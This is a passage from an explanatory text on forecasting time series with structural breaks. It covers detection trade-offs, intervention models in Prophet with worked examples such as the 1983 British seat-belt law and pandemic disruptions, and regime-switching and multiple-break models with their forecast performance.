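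| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 465 | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 9,600 | 84 | 16 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes only six periods longer, because the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it. A higher threshold is often worthwhile for a company that monitors many series, since with 1,000 daily series and a threshold of 5, it would get about two false alarms a day.

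The right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends on how much harm each does. Mozilla's existing alert system is very cautious. In Besbes and colleagues' benchmark, 99% of its alerts were correct, but it found only 58% of the marked changes. One false alert took an engineer about four working days to investigate. The database company MongoDB accepts more false alarms because, according to Costa and colleagues, it considers a missed slowdown worse than an unnecessary check.

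Detection can also be much harder on real data than the table suggests. On Mozilla's series, CUSUM with default settings scored an F1 of 0.220, below the 0.263 for a rule that reported a break every 300 observations. Bayesian online detection scored 0.633. Besbes and colleagues attribute the weak results of most online methods to their sensitivity to settings. A forecaster should therefore test a monitor on past data before relying on it, and record both its false alarms and its delays. This test doesn't show whether reacting to the alarms improves forecasts.

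### Why recent breaks are the hardest to date

A test for a jump compares the average before a date with the average after it, so it needs enough data on both sides. With n₁ observations before the break and n₂ after, a jump of δ standard deviations adds about

δ² · n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

to the test statistic. For a jump of one standard deviation in a series of 100 periods, this is 25 if the break is halfway through. It is about 13 with 15 periods left and less than 5 with five periods left. The threshold for an unknown date is about 8.7, so the test will usually find the first break and miss the last. More data from before the break hardly helps, because with five periods left the figure can never exceed 5.

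The usual minimum segment length of 15% of the data also prevents the Bai-Perron method from finding recent breaks. In 84 months of data, it cannot place a break in the last year. A shorter minimum would allow this, but the search may then find false breaks at the end of the data, because two or three values can lie close to a line by chance.

Changes in variance have the same problem. Gurdogan and Menz (2026), in *A Sharp Signal-to-Noise Threshold for Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Breakpoint Estimation*, study a method that compares the variance before and after each date. A few nearly equal values at one end can have a variance close to zero, which makes a break there look like an excellent fit. Adding a small constant to every variance removes this false solution. Even then, the difference between the two periods, relative to the variation within them, has to exceed

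1 / (2√(θ(1 − θ)))

to guarantee that the method finds the break as the data grow, where θ is the break's relative position. The required ratio is 1 for a break in the middle, 1.7 at 90% of the way through and 2.3 at 95%.

The most recent break usually matters most to a forecaster, but it is also the hardest to date from the data. If the series seems to have jumped in the past few periods, the forecaster can often date the break more precisely from a known event, such as a law, a price change or a system update, than from any search of the data. Without such an event, the forecaster can try several possible dates and see how much the forecast changes.

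## Modelling a policy change or shock whose date is known

A forecaster who knows when a law or lockdown began can add a variable for the event and estimate the size of its effect from the data, without having to search for the date. George Box and George Tiao introduced this method, called an intervention model, in 1975. It removes the false ramp that no Prophet setting could fix. But the forecaster has to choose the shape of the effect, and that choice can influence the forecast more than the data do.

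### Steps, pulses, ramps and S-curves

An intervention model adds one term to the usual parts of a series:

y(t) = trend + seasonality + w·x(t) + e(t)

The forecaster supplies the shape x(t), and the program estimates the size w. For an event at time T, the common shapes are:

- **Step:** x(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T onward.
- **Pulse:** x(t) is 1 at T, or for the length of a lockdown, and 0 at all other times.
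- **Ramp:** x(t) rises in a straight line from 0 at T to 1 at T + L, then stays at 1.
- **S-curve:** x(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−κ(t − c))), where c is the date at which half the effect has arrived and κ sets the speed.

Suppose a city cuts its bus fares, and w is 20,000 extra trips a day. The table shows the effect, in thousands of trips a day, for a 12-month ramp and for an S-curve with c = 6 months and κ = 0.5.

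| Shape | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse of one month | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ramp | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| S-curve | 1 | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Ramp that never ends | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

A pulse would suit a single month of free travel. The ramp that never ends is the slope change of Prophet's own trend.

If the effect is a step, the first few months already show its full size. If it is a ramp, they show only how fast it is growing, so the forecaster has to know from elsewhere when it will stop. An S-curve is harder still, because well before its midpoint it is roughly w·exp(κ(t − c)), and doubling w has almost the same effect as moving c earlier by log(2)/κ, or 1.4 months here. An S-curve that ends at 40,000 trips with its midpoint at month 7.4 therefore stays within 400 trips of the original for the first three months, too close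 for the city to tell which curve it was on.

### Adding a step to Prophet

To add a step, the user creates a column of zeros and ones and registers it with the `add_regressor` function before fitting the model. In the earlier shop example, where a competitor cut daily sales from 100 to 60 on day 500, the column is 0 before day 500 and 1 from then on.

The trend then no longer has to bend. Prophet gives these variables a wide normal prior, with a standard deviation of 10 in its scaled units, so a step of 0.4 adds only 0.4²/(2 × 10²) = 0.0008 to the penalty, compared with about 207 for the two bends of the ramp. Prophet therefore estimates a drop of almost exactly 40, leaves the trend flat and forecasts 60 ± 6. When the drop comes on day 850, it also forecasts about 60, whereas the default settings gave 25 for day 1,100.

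The user also has to fill in the column for future dates, as Facebook's *Modeling Holidays and Special Events* explains. These values are assumptions that Prophet cannot check. Ones mean that the competitor stays, and zeros mean that sales return to 100 tomorrow. If the shop expects the competitor to leave when its lease ends in June, the column can switch from 1 to 0 that month.

The effect can be a fixed amount or a percentage. A percentage suits a fare cut that raises ridership by a fifth on both busy and quiet days. Some events also change the weekly pattern. After a move to home working, a commuter railway may lose more passengers on Fridays than on Tuesdays, which a single step can't represent. Facebook describes how to fit separate weekly patterns for dates that the user marks, using the American football season as its example. The railway could use this method by marking dates as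 before or after the change.

### A lockdown as a one-off holiday

Prophet users often enter a lockdown as a holiday instead. If the holiday has no future dates, Prophet estimates its effect but leaves it out of the forecast, so the holiday acts as a pulse and the forecast returns to its earlier path. Packt's *Modeling outliers as special events* recommends this for external events that the user does not expect to recur, such as a World Cup. A pulse suits a shop whose customers all come back after a lockdown. If a fifth of them have permanently switched to online shopping, the forecast will be too high until the user adds a step as well.

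How the user enters the dates also matters. In a discussion in Lightrun's *How to make the model ignore covid for 2021 projections?*, a supermarket's sales had jumped as people stocked up in March 2020, and Prophet predicted another jump for March 2021. The user had entered every day from 11 March to 18 May as a holiday called "lockdown1". Prophet's co-designer Ben Letham replied that this gave all 69 days the same effect. Since sales were mostly normal after the first days, the average effect was small, and Prophet treated the rest of the jump as part of the yearly pattern.

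For example, if sales were 60% above normal for ten days and normal for the other 59, the shared effect would be about 9%, which would leave 51 points of the jump unexplained on each of the ten days.

Letham advised entering a single holiday on 11 March with a window of 68 further days, so that Prophet estimates a separate effect for each day. Each effect fits its single observation almost perfectly, so the lockdown has hardly any influence on the trend or the yearly pattern. The result is close to deleting the 69 days. One difference is that the near-perfect fits make the estimated noise about 5% too small in two years of data.

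### The 1983 British seat-belt law

On 31 January 1983, Britain began requiring drivers and front-seat passengers of cars and most light vans to wear seat belts. *Who doesn't wear seat belts?*, a study of the law 25 years later, reports that front-seat wearing rates rose immediately from about 40% to over 90%. Because behaviour changed so suddenly, a step is the natural shape for the law's effect on casualties.

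Harvey and Durbin, in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, estimated that effect from monthly data. In simplified form, a model of this kind is

log y(t) = a(t) + s(t) + b·z(t) + w·S(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the number of casualties, s(t) is the seasonal pattern and S(t) is the step. The level a(t) can drift a little each month, as in the formula for gradual change. The term b·z(t) allows for other influences. The version of the data in R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* includes the distance driven, the price of petrol and a column of zeros and ones for the law. Harvey and Durbin call this a structural time series model because, unlike the more usual ARIMA approach, it gives the trend and the seasonal pattern their own terms.

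Because the model uses logarithms, the step is a percentage change. A fall of 23% corresponds to w = log(0.77) = −0.26, and every later forecast is 23% lower than it would be without the law. Blakemore, in *TRIAL GOES FULL CIRCLE*, a report in the magazine *Commercial Motor*, quotes the two statisticians' estimates for people killed or seriously injured:

| Group | Covered by the law | Change |
|---|---|---|
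| Car drivers | Yes | −23% |
| Front-seat car passengers | Yes | About −30% |
| Light-van drivers | Yes | −20% |
| Light-van passengers | Yes | −22% |
| Rear-seat car passengers | No | +3% (not significant) |
| Pedestrians | No | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Cyclists | No | +5% (not significant) |

Comparison with groups the law did not cover makes the result much more convincing. A step in February 1983 measures the combined effect of everything that changed that month, including the weather. A mild winter should also have helped rear-seat passengers, but their casualties did not fall. *ROAD CASUALTIES IN GREAT BRITAIN DURING THE FIRST YEAR WITH SEAT-BELT LEGISLATION*, a separate analysis, allowed for trend, season and traffic and also found clear reductions among drivers and front-seat passengers.

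Casualties among people in buses, coaches and heavy lorries rose significantly after January 1983, and the Department of Transport could not readily link the rise to the law, which Parliament later made permanent. The geographer John Adams argued that road safety campaigns had mainly shifted risk from people in vehicles to pedestrians and cyclists. The estimates give this little support, although casualties among cyclists may have risen, since the estimated increase was 5% but not statistically significant.

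Allowing the level to drift makes the estimated effect of a law less certain, because the level could have moved by chance in the month the law took effect. Suppose the museum from the first section raises its prices, and its visitor numbers have the noise and drift assumed there. The estimated effect has a standard error of about 4,300 visitors, however many years of data follow, because only the years close to the price rise help to separate its effect from ordinary drift. If the level were otherwise fixed, ten years of data on each side would reduce the standard error to about 2,200. An analyst who assumes a fixed level when it drifts will therefore be too confident about the effect of a policy.

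### Strategies for a pandemic

The pandemic's closures, partial reopenings and slow recoveries are harder to describe with a few variables than the seat-belt law, which had one start date and no end date. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, compared several ways to handle the disruption, using monthly visitor arrivals to Australia and daily pedestrian counts in Melbourne.

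Australia closed its borders in March 2020. Arrivals fell to 2,250 in April and stayed near zero until late 2021, and the borders officially reopened in February 2022. The researchers made forecasts for the next 12 months at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022. The forecasts for 2020 used no pandemic data, so all of them simply continued the old pattern. The later ones differed:

| Strategy | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
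|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive models (exponential smoothing, ARIMA) | Low, like recent months | Too flat | Rising, with wide intervals |
| Step and ramp | Fairly good | Much too high | Much better |
| Set the disrupted months to missing | A normal year | A normal year | Much better, but intervals too narrow |
| Replace them with estimates | A normal year | A normal year | Similar, with even narrower intervals |
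| Average of all of these | Poor | Poor | Reasonably good |

The intervention model had a step that began in March 2020 and a ramp that began in October 2021, and both ended in October 2022. (These dates come from a figure caption and fit the border closure, but the paper's text gives different ones.) The step alone worked well for 2021, when the borders stayed shut. At the end of 2021, the model had only three months of data, October to December, to estimate the ramp. It greatly overestimated the slope and extended it through most of 2022.

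The researchers had taken logarithms to keep the forecasts positive, which made the error worse. On a log scale, a straight ramp means growth by the same percentage every month. If arrivals had doubled each month until December, a ramp lasting until October would multiply them by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Overestimating the monthly log slope by only 0.1 makes the forecast 2.7 times too high after ten months.

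A forecaster could have reduced the error by fixing the ramp's end point instead of its slope. Suppose arrivals had fallen to 1% of normal. Returning to normal over the ramp's 13 months would require a log slope of log(100)/13 = 0.35, or growth of about 42% a month. Assuming full recovery by October 2022 might still have been too optimistic, but the forecast could not have climbed far past the old level.

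Setting the closed months to missing produces a forecast of how many visitors would have come without the pandemic. This helps measure losses, but it doesn't help an airport plan its staffing for 2021. Replacing the missing months with estimates, here the average of the same month in the three years before March 2020, gives nearly the same central forecast. But the model then treats 32 estimates as real data, so its intervals are too narrow. Averaging the forecasts from all the strategies worked badly for 2021 because some assumed closed borders and others assumed a normal year.

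The Melbourne data cover 2019 to 2021, with six lockdowns of between 5 and 111 days. Each week, the researchers forecast the next seven days. ARIMA models with no information about lockdowns mostly adapted, taking a few weeks in the first lockdown and a day or two in each later one. Adding a pulse for the lockdown periods worked a little better, except around the first lockdown, when many people began staying at home before it started and were slow to return afterwards. Moving the start of that lockdown eight days earlier in the model did not fully correct for this. An average of the two methods also did fairly well.

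The advantage of the lockdown variable depends on knowing a week ahead whether there will be a lockdown, which a forecaster in Melbourne could not always have known. The comparison also covers only two series and relies on plots instead of accuracy scores. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar argue that a single score would be misleading because some of the strategies are not meant to predict the disruption.

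They recommend an intervention model when the disruption is simple to describe, and an adaptive model when it is complex, when its timing is unknown or when the future is likely to differ greatly from the past. If the user needs forecasts only for the period after the disruption, they suggest treating the disrupted data as missing. They also see promise in giving disrupted months a low weight, as a compromise between using and deleting them. They did not test this because most forecasting software doesn't accept weights.

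### Airbnb's booking times

Airbnb earns its fees when guests travel, so its revenue forecasts depend on how far ahead they book. Katz explains in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that the number of bookings and these lead times both changed in March 2020, and that models which forecast trips directly could not separate the two changes. The company therefore began to forecast the number of bookings and the share at each lead time separately, and then multiply them. By late 2021 the number of bookings had largely recovered, but the separate series showed a change that the totals hid, with guests still booking closer to their trips than before the pandemic.

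Airbnb first tried a separate zero-one variable for each disruption, such as the first lockdowns and the Delta and Omicron waves. The model fitted past data well but forecast badly, because a variable for the Delta wave measures only that wave's effect and provides no estimate for the next one.

Katz (2025), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, replaced these variables with a single shift:

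shift(t) = Δ · G(t) · v

The direction v determines which shares gain and which lose, and Δ is the size of the shift. G(t) is an S-curve, rescaled so that it is exactly 0 in February 2020 and then rises toward 1. The model applies the shift to the logarithms of ratios between shares, which keeps every share positive and the total at 100%.

Suppose 30% of bookings are for the same month, 30% for one or two months ahead and 40% for later. A full shift doubles the weight of the first group and halves that of the last, giving weights of 60, 30 and 20. Dividing by their total gives shares of 55%, 27% and 18%. Halfway through the transition, the multipliers are √2 and 1/√2, so the shares are 42%, 30% and 28%. The model can therefore forecast the rest of a partly completed transition.

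The test used monthly data from four world regions, with ten lead-time groups. It compared the S-curve with two other models, one with no break and one with a plain step in March 2020. The error measure is the Aitchison distance, which compares ratios between shares, and lower is better.

| Model | Error, 1 month ahead | Coverage of 80% intervals | Error, 6 months ahead | Coverage of 80% intervals |
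|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.209 | 53.6% | 1.067 | 43.8% |
| Step | 0.932 | 66.1% | 0.664 | 56.3% |
| S-curve | 0.921 | 79.6% | 0.768 | 75.0% |

The S-curve reduced the one-month error by 24%. Airbnb's post gives both 24% and 31%, but the higher figure matches the error of 0.83 in the paper's first version, which Katz later revised. According to the post, the test ran from July 2020 to March 2021, but the paper's data end in January 2021.

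The plain step reduced the error by 23%, so nearly all the gain in accuracy came from including a break at all. At six months the step was more accurate than the S-curve. The S-curve gave better intervals. Katz attributes this to the step applying the whole change at once, which misrepresents a gradual transition and makes the intervals too narrow. The evidence is limited because the 28 one-month forecasts cover the same seven months in each region, and there were only eight forecasts at six months.

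The S-curve did less well in a second test, on how long guests stayed. Stays of 28 nights or more became much more common in mid-2020 and then partly fell back. An S-curve can only rise, so it cannot follow a reversal. The step had a one-month error of 0.212, against 0.247 for the S-curve and 0.341 with no break, and both break models had adequate intervals. Katz concludes that the S-curve is better when a change runs mainly in one direction and reliable intervals matter most, and the step when the change may reverse or the central forecast matters most.

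Users should also be careful about treating the estimated direction as an explanation. The model found roughly the right direction in only 77.5% of 400 simulated series, although its intervals for the average shares were reliable whether or not it did.

### When a rule limits supply

A step can also fail because it describes the wrong part of the market. Katz (2026), in *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets*, considers a city that introduces a registration rule for holiday rentals. Bookings cannot exceed either demand or supply:

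bookings ≤ min(demand, supply)

Suppose guests want 900 nights a week and hosts offer 1,000, so guests book 900. The rule then cuts supply to 600, and bookings fall to 600. A forecaster who adds a step of −300 will fit the new level. But if demand grows by 10%, to 990 nights, the model will forecast 690, while bookings stay at 600 because hosts offer no more.

The city could make the opposite mistake and conclude from the fall in bookings that fewer tourists want to come. To avoid both errors, the forecaster needs separate data on supply. Outsiders have trouble getting such data because public calendars don't distinguish booked nights from nights the host has blocked. The limit is also less strict over longer periods, since guests can move to other districts and new hosts may register.

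### Entering an expert's estimate before the event

Prophet cannot estimate the effect of an event that has not happened yet, such as a law that comes into force next month. The column for the law is zero throughout the history, so the program stops with an error. The forecaster could add an expected effect to the forecast by hand, but would then have to decide how to revise it as data arrived.

The drug company AstraZeneca's open-source program judgyprophet does this revision automatically. In AstraZeneca's *Trend Events*, a tutorial for the program, a forecaster in April 2020 expects entry into a new market in September to raise the slope of the trend by 6 a month. The program uses 6 as it stands until September, and afterwards treats it as a prior that the data can correct. With normal distributions, the general rule for combining the two is

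estimate = (m/s² + d/v²) / (1/s² + 1/v²)

Here m is the expert's figure and s its uncertainty, while d is the effect in the data so far and v its standard error. Suppose the expert says 6, give or take 2, and the effect in the first months is 3, with a standard error of 2. The combined estimate is 4.5. If more data reduce v to 1 and d is still 3, the estimate falls to 3.6. With the same data, it would be 5.4 if the expert had been overconfident and set s at 0.5. In the tutorial the expert's figure was too high, and by January 2021 the program had lowered it but still forecast slightly too much growth.

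A new product often sells quickly at first and then levels off, so judgyprophet lets the extra growth shrink by a constant factor each month. The user has to choose this factor, because AstraZeneca found that the program estimated it inaccurately. Extra growth of 5 a month eventually adds about 28 with a factor of 0.85, but 45 with a factor of 0.9. AstraZeneca suggests taking the factor from similar launches or testing several on past data. The user also supplies the date, which the program doesn't correct. If a launch that should add 6 a month slips by three months, every later forecast is 18 too high until someone changes the date.

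An expert can enter jumps in level in the same way, which suits a price change or a new law. Only events the user names affect forecast growth or levels. Judgyprophet can also look for unexpected changes in past data, but AstraZeneca advises caution because this option may overreact to noise in a series.

### An intervention for every surprise

A program that accepts interventions makes it easy to add one whenever the model misses. Each addition improves the fit to past data but removes evidence of how wrong the forecast can be.

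If a series has only normally distributed noise and an analyst adds a pulse for every value more than two standard deviations from the forecast, about one value in 22 will get a pulse. The standard deviation estimated from the remaining values will be 12% too low, and an 80% interval based on it will cover only about 74% of future values. If the analyst repeats the procedure with this lower estimate, more values will exceed the two-standard-deviation limit.

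An unnecessary step does more harm than an unnecessary pulse, because the model can no longer use earlier data to estimate the current level. Adding parameters is especially risky soon after a break. When Katz added 144 parameters to the lead-time model for links between the shares, its one-month error was 1.461, worse than the 1.209 of the model with no break.

To guard against this, the analyst can list the events that need a variable, and the expected direction of each effect, before looking at the residuals. A series that the event should not have affected provides a further check, as the series for rear-seat passengers did for the seat-belt law.

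Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar note that the line between a disruption and an ordinary influence, such as a promotion or a seasonal storm, can be subjective. Suppose storms have closed a port for part of four months in the last 12 years. If the model has a pulse for each of those months, its prediction interval for next year doesn't allow for another closure. But at that rate, the chance of at least one such month next year is about 29%. The forecaster can keep the four pulses, so that the storms don't distort the trend, and add storms of similar size to the simulated futures, with a chance of 1 in 36 each month.

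## Regime-switching models for states that return

Storms like those that closed the port will probably recur, and so will recessions. Giving each past recession its own intervention variable would not help forecast the next one, as Airbnb found with its variables for pandemic waves. A regime-switching model instead treats all recessions as periods in the same state, so it can use past recessions to estimate what to expect in a new one.

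The director in the museum example knew which regime applied because part of the building was either open or shut. A forecaster can't observe the state of an economy that directly and has to infer it from the data.

### Hamilton's model of hidden states

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, proposed a way to do this. The survey Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives the simplest version:

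y(t) = m(s) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the growth of output in quarter t, and s is the hidden state, 1 for an expansion and 2 for a recession. Each state has its own average growth, m₁ or m₂, and e(t) is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability p₁₁ and a recession with probability p₂₂. The switching is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how long it has lasted.

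Suppose output grows by an average of 1% a quarter in expansions and shrinks by an average of 0.5% a quarter in recessions, with σ = 0.8, p₁₁ = 0.9 and p₂₂ = 0.75. A state lasts 1/(1 − p) quarters on average, which gives ten quarters for expansions and four for recessions.

The forecaster updates the probability of a recession each quarter with a calculation called a filter. Suppose the probability was 0.1 based on last quarter's figures, and output has now fallen by 1%.

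1. **Predict the state.** Before looking at the new figure, the chance of a recession this quarter is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.165.
2. **Compare the states.** Growth of −1% has a probability density of 0.410 in a recession and 0.022 in an expansion.
3. **Combine the two.** The new probability of a recession is (0.165 × 0.410) / (0.165 × 0.410 + 0.835 × 0.022) = 0.79.

Bayesian online detection applies Bayes' rule in much the same way, but it has to estimate the level after a break from scratch. With a regime-switching model, the forecaster already has an estimate of growth in a recession from earlier recessions.

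The probability of a recession next quarter is 0.787 × 0.75 + 0.213 × 0.1 = 0.612, so the growth forecast is 0.612 × (−0.5) + 0.388 × 1, or about +0.08%. Like the museum director's forecast of 85,000 visitors, it averages the values expected in two states and is close to neither. Uncertainty about the state also raises the forecast's standard deviation to 1.08, compared with 0.8 for the noise alone.

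Later data change the estimates for earlier quarters. The probability that this quarter was a recession drops from 79% to 60% if output grows by 1% next quarter, and rises to 95% if output falls by 1% again. Economists call these revised figures smoothed probabilities. Like other two-sided estimates, they are more useful for studying the past than for forecasting.

### How the forecast returns to the average

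For k quarters ahead, the growth forecast is

μ + φᵏ·(m − μ), with φ = p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1

where μ is the long-run average and m is the average growth implied by the current probabilities. In the example, μ is 0.57, φ is 0.65 and m is −0.18.

| Quarters ahead | Probability of recession | Growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | +0.08% |
| 2 | 50% | +0.25% |
| 4 | 38% | +0.44% |
| 8 | 30% | +0.55% |
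| Long run | 29% | +0.57% |

Prophet would extend the latest slope indefinitely. In a regime-switching model, the current state of the economy affects the forecast less with each quarter ahead, and after two years it makes almost no difference.

### What Hamilton found for US output

Hamilton applied a fuller version of the model to postwar US output and found that growth repeatedly switched between a positive and a negative rate. He suggested that these switches could define recessions objectively. The statsmodels tutorial *Markov switching autoregression models* reproduces his estimates with data from 1951 to 1984. Growth averages 1.16% a quarter in one state, which lasts about ten quarters on average, and −0.36% in the other, which lasts about four.

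The 1989 paper also estimated that a typical recession goes with a permanent drop of 3% in the level of output. The reproduced figures show where a number of this size comes from. Growth is 1.52 points lower in a recession, and φ is 0.66, so learning that the economy is in recession lowers the long-run forecast of output by

1.52 × (0.66 + 0.66² + 0.66³ + …) ≈ 2.9%

But the model has no state in which output catches up after a recession. Its design therefore implies some permanent loss of output, and the data determine only the size of that loss. A forecaster who expects a rebound would have to add a third state for it.

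A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when US recessions begin and end. For 1947 to 2004, Hamilton's 2016 survey compares averages based on the committee's dates with estimates from output data alone. Growth figures are annual rates.

| | Using the NBER's dates | Using output data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in expansions | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Growth in recessions | −1.2% | −0.5% |
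| Standard deviation of growth | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Chance that an expansion continues | 95% | 92% |
| Chance that a recession continues | 78% | 74% |

The estimates in the last column do not use the committee's dates, so the close match is good evidence that the two states correspond to something economists recognise.

States can also differ in variance rather than growth. In another statsmodels example, monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 1986 switch between three states with standard deviations of about 3.5%, 6.3% and 17.6%. The average return is the same in each state, so only the prediction interval depends on the state. It should be about five times as wide in the most turbulent state as in the calmest.

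### Letting the chance of a switch vary

With fixed probabilities, the chance of leaving an expansion is the same every quarter. A forecaster can instead let it depend on another series. A statsmodels example uses monthly industrial production from 1948 to 1991 and an index of leading indicators, which tend to turn before the rest of the economy. When the index grows at its usual rate, the chance of moving into the low state in the next month is 1.3%. The chance rises to 7% when the index's growth is one percentage point below usual and 31% when it is two points below.

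This gives the forecaster some warning of a switch, mostly from the index rather than from the past pattern of switching. The evidence that the index also affects how long the low state lasts is weaker (p = 0.08).

### When the next regime is new

A museum that closes a wing from time to time has two familiar levels of attendance. If a rival museum opens nearby, attendance may instead settle at a level it has never had before. One-way break models are designed for this second case. In them, a series either stays in its current regime or moves to a new one, and never returns to an earlier one.

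The standard version (Chib, 1998) describes past breaks but gives no way to forecast the next one. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) extended it in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* by assuming that the parameters of every regime, past and future, come from one common distribution, which they estimate from the past regimes. If past levels were similar, the next one will probably be similar too, and if they varied widely, the forecast after a break will be very uncertain. The final forecast averages the forecasts for no break, one break or several, weighting each by its probability.

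*Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks* (Koop and Potter, 2007) develops a related model that does not fix the number of past breaks in advance. It covers cases from a few large breaks to a small change in every period. After a break, the model centres the new parameters on the previous ones instead of on a common average.

The two assumptions lead to different long-range forecasts. Suppose the museum's level is now 80,000 visitors, yearly noise has a standard deviation of 5,000, and there is a 10% chance of a break each year. Under the first assumption, the level after a break comes from a distribution with a mean of 90,000 and a standard deviation of 15,000. Under the second, the change in level has a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The table gives forecasts in thousands, with their standard deviations in brackets.

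| Years ahead | No future breaks | Common distribution | Centred on the latest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 (5) | 81 (8) | 80 (7) |
| 5 | 80 (5) | 84 (12) | 80 (12) |
| 20 | 80 (5) | 89 (15) | 80 (22) |

Even one year ahead, allowing for breaks widens the forecast by about half. After that, the common distribution pulls the forecast toward 90 and the uncertainty levels off, which suits a museum whose attendance has always stayed within a certain range. In the other version, the forecast stays at 80 while the uncertainty keeps growing, which suits a museum whose past levels are little guide to where attendance could end up.

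Regime switching is the special case in which the common distribution allows only a few values. Pesaran and colleagues point out that this restriction makes the estimates more precise if the states recur. If they do not, the estimates are wrong however much data the forecaster has.

### Smooth-transition models

In a smooth-transition model, the series can also be partway between two states, and a variable that the forecaster can observe determines how far along it is. For two average levels,

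y(t) = (1 − G)·m₁ + G·m₂ + e(t), with G = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(z − c)))

Here z is the observed variable, c is the value of z at which the series is halfway between the states, and γ controls how sharp the transition is.

Suppose a town uses 100 million litres of water a day in cool weather and 130 million in hot weather. If z is the temperature, c = 25°C and γ = 0.5, the forecast is about 102 million litres at 20°C, 115 at 25°C and 128 at 30°C. If γ were 5, the forecast would jump from 100 to 130 within about two degrees, almost like a switch between two regimes.

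The model can describe either recurring regimes or one-way breaks, depending on z. Here z is the temperature, which rises and falls, so both states return. If z were the date, G would be the S-curve that described the bus fare cut, and the change would be permanent.

Here, a forecast of 115 million litres at 25°C, halfway between the two states, means the town should prepare for about that much. The same forecast from a Markov-switching model would mean that demand was probably close to either 100 or 130 million litres.

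The main difficulty is choosing z. Hamilton notes that z is often a past value of the series, in which case the weights depend on that one value, whereas in a Markov-switching model they depend on the whole history. For longer horizons, the forecaster also needs future values of z. The water company would have to forecast the temperature first. When z is a past value of the series, the forecaster has to simulate the series one step at a time.

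### How well the forecasts do

Pesaran and colleagues tested their model on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, and then forecast each of the next 60 months. Their root mean squared error (RMSE) was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a standard alternative that ignored future breaks and used all the data, and 2.00 for one that ignored future breaks and used only the last five years.

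That is a reduction of about a third, but all 60 forecasts started from December 1997, so the test covers only one episode. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the most extreme tenth of the forecast distribution two thirds of the time when the model allowed no new breaks, and never when it allowed them. Forecasts from many starting dates would show whether the method helps in general or only suited this fall in rates.

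Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2015) ran a much larger comparison in *The contribution of structural break models to forecasting macroeconomic series*, using 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. They made forecasts from 1980 onward, re-estimating every model as each new observation arrived. The eight break models included versions of the two above and models whose parameters drift in every period. The alternatives included simple models fitted to all past data or to a recent window. None of the eight was a Markov-switching model with returning states, so the results are only indirect evidence about Hamilton's approach.

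Besides the RMSE, the study used the predictive likelihood, which is the probability density a forecast gave to the value that occurred. A forecast scores well on this measure only if both its centre and its width are right. The table shows how often a break model came first.

| Series and horizon | Lowest RMSE | Highest predictive likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | 85% | About 20% |
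| Quarterly, 4 quarters ahead | 80% | About 20% |
| Monthly, 1 month ahead | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly, 12 months ahead | 67% | 0% |

The high percentages in the first column overstate the benefit. In most series the best break model's RMSE was within 5% of the best alternative's, and the average difference was not statistically significant. In 10 of the 33 quarterly series where a break model did best one quarter ahead, that model had constantly drifting parameters. The comparison also selects the best model in each group after the outcomes are known, which a forecaster cannot do.

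The simple models did better by predictive likelihood, on average by 3.5% for quarterly series one quarter ahead and by 16% for monthly series a year ahead, though these averages were not significant either. One likely reason is that allowing for future breaks widens the forecasts. In most periods no break occurs, and a forecast that is too wide then gives a lower density to the actual value.

Bauwens and colleagues found at least one break in about three quarters of the series, so the weak results do not mean that breaks are rare. They conclude that no single method always works best and advise choosing a model for each series. For someone forecasting a single sales series, that means including a simple model fitted to a recent window of data in the comparison, since it may well forecast best.

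### Why a good fit often brings little gain

A regime-switching model can describe past recessions very well and still improve forecasts only slightly, partly because even knowing the current state for certain helps little. In the example with growth rates of 1% and −0.5%, always forecasting the long-run average gives an RMSE of 1.05 points one quarter ahead. Knowing the current state for certain would lower the RMSE by only 9%, to 0.95, because noise and future switches would remain. Four quarters ahead, the reduction would be less than 1%.

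An ordinary linear model captures some of this. Hamilton shows that the best linear forecast of such a series comes from an ARIMA-type model with one past value and one past error. In the example, that model's RMSE is 1.00, so even knowing the state perfectly would lower it by only 5%.

**Late recognition** reduces the gain further. Suppose output starts to shrink by 0.5% a quarter, the average for a recession. If the filter's initial probability of recession is 10%, it rises to 53% after the first quarter and 82% after the second, when a recession of average length is half over. Data also arrive late. The recession probabilities that Hamilton reports were calculated using only the figures available at the time and have an excellent record of matching the NBER's dates, but each came out four months after the date it referred to. This record shows that the probabilities are useful for confirming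 a recession, but not that anyone could have forecast one.

The first quarter of a recession is the hardest to forecast. When the economy is certain to be in an expansion, the growth forecast for the next quarter is +0.85%, even just before a recession. The forecast drops to −0.13% when the economy is certain to be in a recession, so it never gets as low as the −0.5% that is normal for a recession.

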